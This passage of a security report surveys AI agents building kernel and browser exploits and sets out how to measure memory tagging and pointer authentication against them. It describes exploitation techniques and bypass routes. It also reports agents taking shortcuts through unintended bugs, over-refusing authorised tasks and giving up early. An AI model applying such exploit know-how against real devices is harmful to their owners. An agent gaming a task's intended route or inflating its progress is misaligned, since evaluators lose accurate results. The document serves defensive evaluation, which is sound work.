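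Press coverage exaggerated the result somewhat. Daring Fireball's *Aided by Mythos Preview, Researchers Announce MacOS Kernel Exploit* (2026) called the Wall Street Journal's story "heavy on hyperbole and extraordinarily light on technical details". Headlines can easily omit that Calif has not shown the same exploit chain on an iPhone.

### An AI agent attempts the same exploit

In its July challenge, Calif asked entrants to get from an unprivileged account to root on a Mac with full MIE. Calif admitted that the task was artificial, since other bugs might make it easier to get root. It wanted to find out which techniques work against Apple's kernel protections.

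Dang invited the security researcher Matt Suiche by name. Suiche gave the job to Twinkle, an AI agent running on Kimi K3, an open-weight model. The agent reported that it worked for 43 active hours over about eight days and used an estimated 8.8 million tokens. It had not gained root access when the post appeared.

Within the first seven of those hours, the agent confirmed that it could write to kernel memory. It could change four bytes at a time, but only where the nearby memory met certain conditions. It also found a way to read 16 bytes at a time, and worked out the kernel's randomized location on nine boots. The agent checked its writes in several independent ways, including reading the changed bytes back, so this part of the result is fairly solid.

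It then spent most of the remaining 36 hours trying to use the write to gain root. Twinkle reports that two of the obvious routes were blocked because the credentials were in read-only memory, where any write caused a fault, and the useful object pointers were signed. A data-only chain like Calif's has to avoid the same two obstacles.

The agent twice changed a setting that turns off part of Apple's code-signing enforcement. It inferred that the change had taken effect because the system became unstable in the expected way. This is weaker evidence than reading the value back, because a misplaced kernel write can also make a system unstable. Even if the change worked, turning off code-signing checks is not the same as becoming root.

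Address randomisation delayed the agent longest. To use its write reliably, the agent needed the address of at least one of the records it had planted in kernel memory. The WebDAV leak was supposed to supply this, but the test machine had so little activity that the leaked buffer usually contained no useful data. The same leak should reveal more on a Mac in normal use. The agent spent a long time trying to solve the problem by analysis before it concluded that success depended on chance at each boot and built a system to restart and retry automatically. It identifies poor judgement about randomness as its main weakness.

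This weakness matters for memory tagging, which also makes an attack's success depend partly on chance. An agent may waste hours looking for a deterministic explanation of every failed attempt, when an expert would just try again. But once the agent understands the odds, it can retry for days without tiring.

Crashes barely set the agent back in this test. It crashed the kernel repeatedly and used each crash report as data, going through about 70 restarts in one phase alone. An attacker would have trouble hiding that many restarts on someone else's Mac, but could rehearse on their own machine first. They would learn how the bug behaves, though not the random addresses or tags on the victim's Mac.

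Suiche did not choose the techniques but gave a small amount of expert help by reviewing the work, with comments such as "that's a dead end, look at the crash logs". The agent also started with Calif's explanation of both bugs, so the attempt tests exploitation, not discovery. The agent predicts that it needs only luck or a better leak to get the rest of the way to root, but Calif says human expertise counted most in the last steps.

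Suiche also has an interest in the result, because he is building a research team around AI agents for security work. In the post, he argues for open-weight models, claiming that guardrails on Anthropic and OpenAI models would have ended the project at its first crash report. If so, the models an attacker can use without approval may matter more than the strongest models that exist. Suiche promised a second part comparing the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but his blog did not list one on 10 September. No other team's complete solution has come to light, so the challenge does not yet allow the comparison between people, AI and mixed teams that made it promising.

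### Was tagging on in the virtual machine?

The agent's main target was a virtual machine on a Mac with an M5 Max chip. The chip supports MIE, but the kernel inside the virtual machine may not have used it. That kernel was a special build for virtual hardware, and a virtual machine can only use processor features that the software running it makes available.

Twinkle says "every mitigation" was on. It names kernel address randomisation, pointer authentication, protected page tables and System Integrity Protection (which restricts even the root user), but not memory tagging.

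The crashes provide better evidence. The agent probed many kernel addresses with pointers it had made up. If those addresses had been in tagged memory and the checks had been on, most probes with a guessed tag would have failed with a tag error. Twinkle explains its crashes in detail and attributes them to misaligned addresses, invalid locks and memory that the kernel had deliberately filled with junk after freeing it. It never mentions a tag error. The heap addresses it prints also all have the same top bits, whereas tagged pointers would vary there. Tagging was probably off, although the agent may have removed the tags before printing, and some of the memory it probed may have had none.

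If the test ran without memory tagging, the agent's failure to reach root does not show whether tagging works. The agent faced pointer authentication, read-only credentials and address randomisation, and on a real M5 it would have faced tagging as well. Some of its successes might still carry over to an M5, because several of its confirmed writes went to fixed kernel variables, which the allocator does not tag.

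Anyone who repeats the test can settle the question in a few minutes by deliberately using a pointer with the wrong tag inside the virtual machine's kernel and reading the crash report. If the report shows a tag error, the checks are on. If the kernel keeps running or crashes for another reason, the result belongs in the claim sheet as a test without MIE.

### Apple exploits since the challenge

Researchers have announced several more attacks on Apple devices since August 2026. An attack counts as an MIE failure only if it used memory corruption and MIE was enabled in the program it attacked.

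| Attack | Memory corruption? | Device with MIE? | MIE on in the attacked program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| macOS Screen Sharing, August | No | Depends on the Mac | Makes no difference |
| WeChat worm, September | Yes | Yes, an iPhone 17e | Not disclosed |
| CoreGraphics flaw, September | Yes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Signal and iMessage demonstrations, October | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
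| Exclaves research, November | Not disclosed | Very likely | Not disclosed |

The Screen Sharing attack is the clearest example of an exploit that is not evidence about memory protections. On 6 August, Apple released an emergency update for a flaw that let anyone on the network log in to a Mac as any user if Screen Sharing was on. Esser (2026), in *Password Fiction*, describes how Calif compared the update with the previous version and had a working exploit about four hours later. Iru's *Inside the screensharingd bugs* describes this flaw and an earlier one, fixed in macOS 26.6, as errors in the authentication code's logic. The program accepted a login it should have refused, and every pointer involved could have been valid. The attack is still important evidence of how quickly people can turn a fix into an exploit.

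The WeChat worm in Calif's *WeWorm* (2026) comes closer to testing MIE. It exploits a memory-corruption bug in WeChat's voice-call code. An attacker on the victim's friend list could take over the account while the phone was still ringing, then call the victim's contacts and repeat the attack. Calif demonstrated it on two Pixel 10a phones and an iPhone 17e. TNW's *Researchers used AI to build a WeChat worm* reports that Tencent, WeChat's owner, confirmed the flaw and says it has fixed it. There are no reports of real attacks using the worm.

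The iPhone 17e belongs to the generation with MIE, but outside developers have to opt in, and neither Calif nor Tencent has said whether WeChat had done so. If WeChat had opted in, the worm would be the first known remote attack to get past MIE on an iPhone and far more serious than the Mac exploit. Otherwise, it shows what can happen when an app leaves MIE off. An evaluator who knows nothing about the bug can still check whether the affected version of the app requests the protection.

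The worm also stayed within WeChat. It gave the attacker the account, but Calif says that taking over the whole phone would require other bugs. Calif has not demonstrated that later stage, where the kernel's MIE protection would apply.

Calif gives AI more credit for the worm than for the M5 exploit. Its AI discovered the bug in July, but its engineers learned of it only on 23 July. According to Calif, AI can already do most of the work on such a project, while people supplied the judgement about what to target and how to test it safely. Calif says that finding the bug and writing the first exploit took about two days. Its timeline puts the first working Android exploit a week after 23 July, and the iPhone version three days after that. WeChat banned Calif's accounts for several days in between, so the two days probably count only working time. When judging such claims, it helps to know what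 a reported duration includes.

The flaw in CoreGraphics, Apple's code for drawing images and PDF files, is the only one of these cases that attackers may have used. Intruder's *CVE-2026-86950* (2026) describes it as an out-of-bounds write, a kind of error that tagging can often catch. Apple knew of a report that someone had exploited it on versions of iOS before iOS 27, in an "extremely sophisticated attack" on specific people. Both the iPhone 17 and older phones can run iOS 26, so the version number does not show whether any victim had MIE.

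The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges* (2026) reports that a public test file for the flaw triggers a controlled out-of-bounds write but does not demonstrate code execution. A tester could run the file on an iPhone 16 and an iPhone 17, as with DarkSword, to see whether MIE catches the first bad write. This test would not show whether the attackers had found a way to avoid the check.

On 16 October, Calif demonstrated attacks on iPhones through Signal and iMessage at the Hexacon conference in Paris. Calif's *iPhone* (2026) contains videos of the demonstrations and a promise to release everything "in due time". Calif has not disclosed the phone models, the types of bugs or the state of MIE, so the videos do not yet support a conclusion about MIE.

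The newest case concerns Exclaves, parts of Apple's system that run separately from the main kernel and protect functions such as the camera's indicator light. Tsai (2026), in *Exclave Exploitation and the Camera Indicator Lights*, reprints the summary of a talk that Stefan Esser is due to give at Black Hat Asia. One bug gave the researchers a foothold on older devices. An AI agent then kept finding more bugs until they could also run code on the newest devices. The researchers may have needed more bugs on newer hardware because its protections work but can be defeated with enough bugs, or because the first bug didn't exist in the newer software. To separate the two explanations, Esser would have to say whether the first bug was still present on the newest devices and, if so, which check stopped it.

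## Measuring AI attackers with protections on and off

Neither Calif's M5 exploit nor the Kimi K3 agent's attempt on the same bugs shows how much harder memory tagging made the work. To measure that, an evaluator runs the same AI agent on the same bugs with the same budget, once with the protection off and once with it on, and repeats each condition many times. Suppose an agent exploits the chat server's use-after-free in 12 of 20 runs with tagging off and in 3 of 20 with tagging on. Tagging very probably caused the drop. If the second set of runs also used a newer model or a longer time limit, the evaluator couldn't tell how much of the difference was due to tagging.

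Four studies from 2026 tested AI agents on real memory-corruption bugs, and one of them switched defences on and off at scale. None did this with pointer authentication or memory tagging, but an evaluator can use their methods to do so.

### ExploitGym: the same bugs with defences off and on

ExploitGym, the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, contains 898 real bugs: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the V8 JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. As in the kernel tasks on the claim sheet, the agent is given a bug and has two hours to obtain a protected secret. If an attempt fails, the agent can reset the target and try again.

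With the defences off, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the bugs and GPT-5.5 exploited 120. The researchers then turned on standard defences and reran the tasks each model had solved.

| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |

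The defences helped less against stronger models. With the defences on, Mythos Preview kept 29% of its exploits, GPT-5.5 kept 18% and GPT-5.4 kept 6%. Four weaker models solved 38 tasks in total with the defences off and none with them on. Anyone reporting that defences stop most AI-written exploits should therefore name the model they tested.

The researchers switched different defences on and off for each kind of target. For ordinary programs, these were address randomisation and stack canaries. For V8, they were address randomisation and the V8 sandbox. For the kernel, they were kernel address randomisation and a block on user namespaces, a Linux feature that gives an unprivileged process extra powers inside an isolated environment. Unlike the other defences, blocking user namespaces can stop the attacker from reaching the faulty code at all.

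The published comparison enables all of a target's defences together, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. It does show how the agents got past them. Some got past address randomisation by changing only the lowest part of a pointer, which randomisation leaves alone, and guessing any remaining bits. Pointer authentication should catch this on a signed pointer, since the signature covers the whole address. Some agents changed settings that the kernel stores as text in writable memory. This is a data-only attack, so signed code pointers would not stop it.

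In one of its successes, GPT-5.4 exploited a bug that looked unpromising. The input it was given crashed only a debugging build of V8 and caused a harmless error on the normal build. The agent worked out what the bug depended on, turned it into an out-of-bounds read, and extended that to read any memory in the process. It then took control through a forged function table. When the researchers turned the defences back on, the agent could no longer run its own code.

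### Why the published drop is too large

The fall from 157 to 45 probably overstates the defences' effect, because the researchers re-ran only the tasks a model had already solved. AI agents behave differently from run to run, so some of the 157 successes were lucky, and an agent that repeated those tasks with nothing changed would fail some of them.

The researchers did not publish a repeat run with the defences still off, but *ExploitBench* allows a rough estimate of the result. Lee and Brumley ran Mythos Preview three times on each of their V8 bugs. Among the bugs it fully exploited at least once, it typically succeeded in two of the three runs. If the same held in ExploitGym, a repeat with the defences off would have produced about 105 successes. The 45 successes with defences on would then be 43% of this fairer baseline, instead of 29% of the original one.

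The selection also left out the 741 bugs that Mythos Preview failed to exploit with the defences off, so nobody tried them again with the defences on. Some of them were exploitable, since agents solved 239 tasks across all models and some longer runs. A second attempt might have exploited a few of the 741 even with every defence on, and the results would miss those successes.

Both problems make the defences look stronger than they are. The remedy is to test every bug in both settings, whatever the result in the first, and to repeat some runs with nothing changed.

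### How a time limit can turn a delay into a barrier

In ExploitGym, 36% of GPT-5.5's runs and 24% of Mythos Preview's ran out of time. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to six hours for two of the models, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, at roughly 15 exploits. Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours and had not clearly levelled off.

The time limit affects how strong a protection appears. Mythos Preview's successful runs took 55 minutes on average. A defence that added 90 minutes to each would push the typical run past the two-hour limit and eliminate most of the successes. With a six-hour limit, the same defence might have little visible effect. An evaluator should plot the number of successes against time with the protection on and off. If the two curves converge, the protection only adds friction. If they remain apart long after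 the unprotected curve has levelled off, the protection is closer to a hard barrier.

Lee and Brumley object to time limits for another reason. Some providers' models respond more slowly than others, so in ExploitGym one model got about eight times as many turns in two hours as another. Lee and Brumley instead limited each run to 300 turns. A turn limit is also fairer if the protected system runs slowly, for example because the evaluator has to emulate the processor.

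### ExploitBench: finding the step that stops an attacker

A test that records only success or failure cannot show where a protection acted. *ExploitBench* can, because it scores each of its 16 capabilities separately. The agent gets the fix for the bug as well as a description. Three of the public models and Mythos Preview had these results on the 41 bugs:

| Model | Triggered the bug | Gained a primitive inside the sandbox | Gained one outside it | Ran its own code |
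|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The three public models gained a primitive inside the V8 sandbox in 41 cases but got outside it in only two. Mythos Preview got out in 21 of 35. The sandbox was on in every run, so these results don't show whether it was what stopped the public models. Those models might have failed at the next step even with the sandbox off.

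The same ladder would be very useful for testing hardware protections, because each protection should affect particular steps. Memory tagging should reduce success from the first bad access onwards. Signing code pointers with pointer authentication should reduce success only at the last steps, where the attacker takes over control flow. If switching on pointer authentication made an agent worse at triggering bugs, the "on" and "off" setups would probably differ in some way the evaluator had not intended.

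*ExploitBench* also shows how much the software around a model can change the result. When the researchers added automatic prompts that told the agent to keep going or to submit what it had, the number of bugs on which GPT-5.5 gained a primitive inside the sandbox rose from 13 to 22. The number for Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in connection failures. GPT-5.5 fully exploited a bug only when it ran in OpenAI's own command-line tool, where each run cost about $10 instead of $51. These effects are as large as those of many protections, so the surrounding software has to be identical with protections on and off.

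### Heelan's test with a hardware shadow stack

*On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (Heelan, 2026) is the closest of the four studies to a test of a hardware integrity check, though it is a much smaller experiment. Heelan gave agents built on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine, and set six challenges with different defences and goals, such as opening a command shell or writing a file. The agents wrote over 40 different exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six challenges, and Opus 4.5 solved four.

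In the hardest challenge, the agent had to write specified text to a specified file. The protections included a shadow stack enforced by the processor, address randomisation, non-executable memory, fine-grained control-flow integrity, read-only tables of library addresses and a sandbox that stopped the program from starting a shell. Heelan had also removed QuickJS's own functions for using files.

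The shadow stack ruled out return-oriented programming, so GPT-5.2 chained seven function calls through the code that the standard C library runs when a program exits. This took just over three hours and 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers charge for). That run cost about $50, but the total was nearer $150 because Heelan ran several agents in parallel.

The shadow stack worked as intended here, and the agent succeeded by avoiding it. Heelan says the exploits used known gaps in the defences and did not break any of them in a new way. Human exploit writers usually do the same. An agent facing pointer authentication would probably also look for unsigned pointers and useful data before trying to forge a signature.

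The experiment can't show how often such defences fail, because all 40 exploits start from one bug in one program. QuickJS is also at least ten times simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox. The goals changed along with the defences, so the harder challenges don't show what the shadow stack added by itself.

Heelan distinguishes between work an agent can do offline, on its own copy of the target, where a mistake has no consequences, and work it has to do on the victim's system, where one wrong step may end the attack. Writing an exploit is mostly offline work, which suits AI agents well. The random tags used in memory tagging bring some of the risk back to the victim's device. A benchmark that lets the agent reset without penalty measures only the offline part.

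### Aftershock: from public fixes to working Android exploits

In the other three studies, researchers gave the agent a bug. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether agents could turn public Linux kernel fixes into attacks on Android phones that had not yet received the fixes. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model.

Their system began with 10,301 published kernel vulnerabilities and filtered out those that an ordinary Android app could not reach or that did not seem to corrupt or leak memory. This left 152 candidates. An agent tried to trigger each one from an ordinary app on a virtual Android device and succeeded with 38. The agent then tried to build an exploit that took full control of the device, with a limit of $1,250 per bug.

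The agent produced working exploits for 17 bugs. A separate program checked each exploit on a fresh virtual device that the agent could not see into. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321. Including failed attempts and filtering, the average cost was $1,692 per exploit. Fifteen of the 17 exploits worked in at least eight of ten trials.

The researchers tried nine of the exploits on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. The agent adapted them successfully in 12 of 14 trials, and both failures involved the same bug, whose timing differed on the Pixel 9.

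The spending limit strongly affected these numbers. The agent ran out of money in 16 of the 21 failures and concluded that no exploit was possible in the other five. A protection that doubled the cost of every exploit would lower the number of successful exploits in such a test by pushing some over the limit, even if it permanently blocked none of them.

#### Were pointer authentication and tagging on?

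Shehada and Qian never mention pointer authentication. The defences they list as active are randomised kernel addresses, control-flow integrity, Android's app restrictions and two features that stop the kernel from using an app's memory by mistake. They also note that a known weakness had already defeated the address randomisation on these devices.

Memory tagging comes up only in a remark about a bug that the agent moved to another kernel version, where an option called hardware-tag KASAN had changed the spacing of objects in memory. This option uses MTE to detect memory errors, but a kernel can include it with the checks turned off. The Pixel 9 and 10 very probably have the tagging hardware, since the Pixel 8 did, but their kernels may not have used it. The 17 exploits therefore can't count as failures of either protection.

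Judging by the methods used, signing code pointers would probably have stopped few of these attacks. Most of the exploits edited or replaced the kernel's record of a process's permissions, and others corrupted page tables or cached program files. The researchers classify only one as replacing a function pointer, and that agent chose a function of the same type, so control-flow integrity let it through. Memory tagging, which acts earlier in an attack, might have stopped more.

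#### How long the phones stayed exposed

Fixes took a median of 181 days to get from the public Linux kernel to Pixel phones, based on only eight combinations of a bug and a phone model. Another nine combinations had not received a fix when the study ended, after a median of at least 154 days, so the true median could well be longer.

Most of the delay came at the end of the process. For Google's monthly kernel versions that started out vulnerable and were later fixed, the median wait for the fix was 21.5 days. In one case, a fixed kernel version was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still running an older one on 15 September, after three system updates. Google's security bulletins had listed only three of the 17 bugs, so phone makers may not have realised that the others were urgent.

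An attacker who starts when the fix becomes public needs a median of 14.3 agent-hours, while the phones stay unpatched for about 4,300 hours. During that time, only the hardware protections and other mitigations can stop the attacker from exploiting the bug. A test of those protections should therefore use recent n-days and give the agent days to work.

### How much stronger the attackers became during 2026

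Any measured effect applies only to the model tested, and models improved very quickly in 2026. Anthropic ran two of its models on the same set of bugs in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 and got partway on 29 more.

In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a run in which its agents confirmed 948 ways to gain administrator access on Linux and wrote fixes for them, for $1.2 million. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per bug. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the older GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 bugs in the same set-up. The new model, GPT-6 Cyber, scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, compared with 32.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Cyber. Mythos Preview's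 157 successes in May amount to 17.5%, although the settings may have differed.

The agents are also finding previously unpublished techniques. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) mentions at least ten in OpenAI's run. OpenAI released no technical details about them, but Shehada and Qian describe five techniques from their own smaller study that they consider new. In one, the agent had to determine whether it had won a race between two threads, but Android does not let apps read the kernel's warnings. The agent found that a system call took 10 milliseconds instead of 1 when the kernel was writing a warning, and used that delay to tell whether it had won.

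None of these figures compares runs with a protection on and off, but they do affect the choice of model for such a test. The model has to succeed fairly often without the protection before a test can show what the protection does. With Opus 4.6 on the Firefox bugs, even a perfect protection could only have reduced the number of exploits from two to zero, which could easily happen by chance.

It also helps to use more than one model, because the best attacker on one set of targets may not be the best on another. GPT-6 Astra, the general model on which OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym with its refusals reduced, according to *OpenAI, 승인된 보안 조직 전용 GPT-6 Cyber 출시* (2026), a Korean summary of the release. But Astra solved more problems than GPT-6 Cyber in a test by the security company Irregular.

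### Shortcuts, refusals and remembered exploits

In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 226 tasks but used the intended bug in only 157 of them. GPT-5.5 obtained it in 210 and used the intended bug in 120. The agent often found a more useful flaw near the one it had been given. Sometimes it abandoned the supplied bug as unworkable and searched the program for another.

Wang and colleagues used AI judges to separate successes in which the agent used the intended bug from those in which it used another. On 58 runs that human experts had also checked, one judge agreed with the experts every time. The other made two mistakes, both times crediting the agent with using the intended bug when it had used a different one.

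A test of a protection should report both how often an agent exploits the intended bug and how often it steals the secrets. Suppose tagging stops the agent from using the chat server's stale pointer, but the agent finds a faulty login rule instead. The count for the intended bug falls because tagging worked. The count of stolen secrets stays the same, so the server's owner has gained nothing.

Refusals can also distort the comparison. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds, even though the researchers had permission to run it without its usual filters. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools. Instructions that mention getting past memory tagging might set off more refusals than instructions that don't, and the resulting drop in exploits would then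 be wrongly attributed to the protection.

Some models also give up too soon. Opus 4.7 solved fewer tasks than the older Opus 4.6 because it often decided early that a bug was not exploitable. Kang and colleagues roughly doubled a model's score on V8 bugs by making it continue. An agent that knows tagging is on may give up sooner for that reason alone. The evaluator can test for this by adding runs in which the agent is told that tagging is on when it is off. If the agent succeeds less often in those runs than in other runs with tagging off, part of the apparent protection comes from the agent giving up early.

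The agent may also remember a published exploit from its training data. *Aftershock* cut off general web access, but that doesn't remove what a model has already learned. Ten of its 38 bugs had published exploits, and the agent succeeded on seven of them (70%), compared with ten of the other 28 (36%). The agent may have remembered some of the exploits, or people may publish exploits for the easier bugs. Six of the exploits published for those seven bugs came out in 2026, perhaps too late for the model to have learned them.

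Most published exploits target systems without memory tagging, so remembering one from training helps an agent more when tagging is off, which makes tagging look more effective than it is. Lee and Brumley reduce this problem by changing addresses and secret values between rounds, which defeated 429 submissions that relied on a fixed address. This stops an agent from pasting in an old answer, but not from remembering the idea behind it. The best remedy is to test with bugs that became public after the model's training ended, or with unpublished ones like Heelan's.

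### A test that switches pointer authentication and tagging

An evaluator could test the agent on an Arm phone or development board that supports both pointer authentication and memory tagging, with neither protection on, each one on alone, and both on. The combined setting shows whether the two protections stop different attacks. Suppose each one alone halves the agent's success. If they work independently, about a quarter of the exploits should survive both. If half survive, the two protections are stopping the same exploits.

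Everything else should match the product that customers use, including address randomisation and the sandbox. The allocator should assign tags in all four settings, and the evaluator should switch only the tag check on or off, so that the memory layout stays the same. Turning off pointer authentication may require a second build of the program without the signing instructions, and the agent needs a copy of whichever build it is attacking. Before each batch, the evaluator should confirm which checks are on by deliberately using a wrong tag and a wrong signature.

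Comparing an iPhone 16 with an iPhone 17 is a weaker test, because the rest of the chip changes along with tagging.

#### Choosing the bugs

The bugs should be a random sample of those recently fixed in the product, including ones that look useless to an attacker. Before testing, the evaluator should sort them by type and write down what each protection ought to do.

| Type of bug | Expected effect of tagging | Expected effect of pointer authentication |
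|---|---|---|
| Overflow into a neighbouring object | Stops nearly all | Helps only if the attacker must forge a signed pointer |
| Use-after-free | Large drop, depending on how many tries the attacker gets | Same |
| Overflow within one object | Little or none | Same |
| Logic error | None | None |

The last two rows check the test itself. If tagging appears to halve the success rate for overflows within one object, something other than the tag check has probably changed.

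Each run should start fresh, with no notes from the other settings. A separate set of runs can give the agent a working exploit for the unprotected system and ask it to adapt the exploit to the protected one. In *Aftershock*, moving an exploit to a newer version of the same kernel cost a median of $12, and moving it to a neighbouring version cost $33. If adapting exploits to get past tag checks cost as little, attackers could soon get their old exploits working again.

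#### Counting attempts

Memory tagging is probabilistic, so the scoring rule can determine the result. For example, a use-after-free exploit might work whenever the stale pointer's tag happens to match, which has a 1 in 16 chance on each attempt.

| Rule for success | Chance that this exploit passes |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 6% |
| At least one success in 10 attempts | 48% |
| At least one success in 50 attempts | 96% |
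| Three successes in a row | 0.02% |

*ExploitGym* lets the agent reset the target and try again, which would make tagging look almost worthless against this exploit. *ExploitBench* gives credit only if a capability works in all three rounds, which would make tagging look almost perfect. Each rule is reasonable for its purpose. *ExploitBench*, for example, is meant to reward reliable exploits.

The evaluator should let the agent practise freely on one device and then attack a second device it has not seen. On the second device, the evaluator records every crash and reports the success rate after 1, 10 and 50 attempts. A phone maker can then use the one-attempt rate to assess the risk from spyware that has to avoid detection, and the owner of a server that restarts automatically can use the 50-attempt rate.

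#### How many bugs

Suppose the agent exploits 30% of the bugs without a protection, and the evaluator wants to be able to detect a fall to 15%. The usual formula for the number of bugs in each setting is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (its power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. Here, n = 7.85 × 0.3375 ÷ 0.0225, or about 118. So the test needs about 120 bugs in each setting.

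The estimate of 240 runs assumes different bugs in the two settings. Testing the agent on the same bugs in both removes much of the noise caused by differences in bug difficulty. Only the bugs with different outcomes then count as evidence. If the agent exploits 20% of the bugs only when the protection is off and 5% only when it is on, about 85 bugs are enough, which takes 170 runs. At Mythos Preview's average of $204 per run in *ExploitBench*, the comparison would cost about $35,000. The saving disappears if the outcomes in the two settings are unrelated, so planning for 120 bugs is safer.

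Evaluators need far more bugs when the attacker rarely succeeds. Mythos Preview exploited 12 of ExploitGym's 193 kernel bugs, or about 6%. To detect a fall from 6% to 3%, an evaluator would need about 750 bugs in each setting. If the model exploited half of the bugs, about 55 in each setting would be enough to detect a fall to a quarter. Using a stronger attacker also makes the test more realistic.

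Repeated runs on the same bug show how reliably the agent can exploit it, which helps separate luck from the effect of the protection. But even 100 runs on one QuickJS bug give very little evidence about the next bug, so they can't replace tests on other bugs.

Even a test of the right size leaves a wide margin of error. If the agent exploits 36 of 120 bugs with tagging off and 18 of another 120 with it on, the estimated drop in its success rate is 15 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 25. The evaluator should publish that range and the result for each bug, so that others can add their own bugs or repeat the test when a stronger model comes out.

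## Estimating what a protection costs an automated attacker

A test with tagging on and off produces a success rate, such as 18 of 120 bugs exploited. The owner of the chat server needs to use this rate to estimate how much an attacker has to spend and how likely the attack is to be detected.

### Development and delivery

The estimate has two parts, following Heelan's distinction between offline work and work on the victim's system. Attackers developing an exploit offline can crash their own copy of the target as often as they like, but a crash while delivering it to the victim's system may alert the victim or lead the vendor to the bug.

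AI has made exploit development much cheaper. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave 21 recent Windows kernel fixes to Mythos Preview, without the source code. The model worked on a virtual machine that crashed as soon as the model triggered a memory bug, and a script returned details of the crash. It built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The researchers point out that a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which they measured.

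A stronger model doesn't improve the odds of a blind guess. If the victim's phone picks one of 16 tags at random, the best model has the same 1 in 16 chance as a simple script. But a stronger model may find a route that needs fewer guesses. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a V8 bug for which the public exploits worked only some of the time. Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Seunghyun Lee, one of the designers of *ExploitBench*, had discussed the same plan with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. When a stronger model comes out, an evaluator should therefore reconsider how many guesses an attack needs, but not the odds of each guess.

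### Odds over several attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails.

With one tag to guess, the chance p that an attempt succeeds is 1/16. The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding within 11 attempts and a 95% chance within 47. If the exploit needs two independent correct guesses in the same attempt, p falls to 1/256, and the attacker needs 178 attempts for an even chance and 766 for a 95% chance.

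Multiplying the odds is correct only if a wrong second guess sends the attacker back to the start. Suppose the chat server runs as two processes, and the attacker must guess one tag in each. If the first process keeps running while the second crashes and restarts, the attacker doesn't have to repeat the first guess. Each guess then takes 16 attempts on average, for a total of 32 instead of 256. An evaluator should check how much of the attacker's progress a crash wipes out.

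Defenders can also limit the number of guesses, n. *Missing mitigations*, from isopenbsdsecu.re, describes Segvguard, a feature that NetBSD has had since 2006. Like protection against password guessing, it imposes longer and longer delays, then a lockout. If the server locks after three crashes, an attacker with one tag to guess has an 18% chance of getting in, and an attacker with two has about a 1% chance. But someone who only wants to take the server offline can trigger the lockout on purpose.

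A limit on attempts per device doesn't stop an attacker from trying many devices once each. If an exploit needs one tag guess, an attacker who sends it to 1,000 phones will infect about 62 and crash something on the other 938. Tagging therefore protects one chosen target much better than a large population, unless the vendor reads its crash reports. A vendor that does can detect the attack almost at once, because the first attempt is 15 times as likely to cause a crash as an infection.

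### How a leak removes the odds

Suppose that, without a leak, each attempt on the chat server depends on two independent tag guesses.

| What the attacker has learned | Guesses left | Success per attempt | Average crashes before success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 in 256 | 255 |
| Enough to avoid one guess | 1 | 1 in 16 | 15 |
| Enough to avoid both | 0 | Certain, if the rest of the exploit works | 0 |

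An attacker who knows the tags, as in the TikTag attacks, can wait for a match before using the stale pointer. A leak that reveals the right value defeats a 16-bit signature as completely as a 4-bit tag, so the length of the secret no longer matters.

The estimate should therefore include the chance that the attacker has a leak. If that chance is L, the chance of success in one attempt is

L + (1 − L) × p

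With one tag to guess and a 30% chance of a leak, the result is 34%. Adding a fifth bit to the tag would halve p but reduce the result only to 32%. Halving the chance of a leak instead would reduce the result to 20%.

Finding a leak is part of developing an exploit, so AI can indirectly improve the odds that the exploit works when delivered. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report nearly a dozen cases in which the model chained two, three or sometimes four vulnerabilities into a working exploit for the Linux kernel. In one, it used the first bug to locate the kernel in memory and the second to read an important data structure, before writing anything to memory.

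### How many bugs the attacker has

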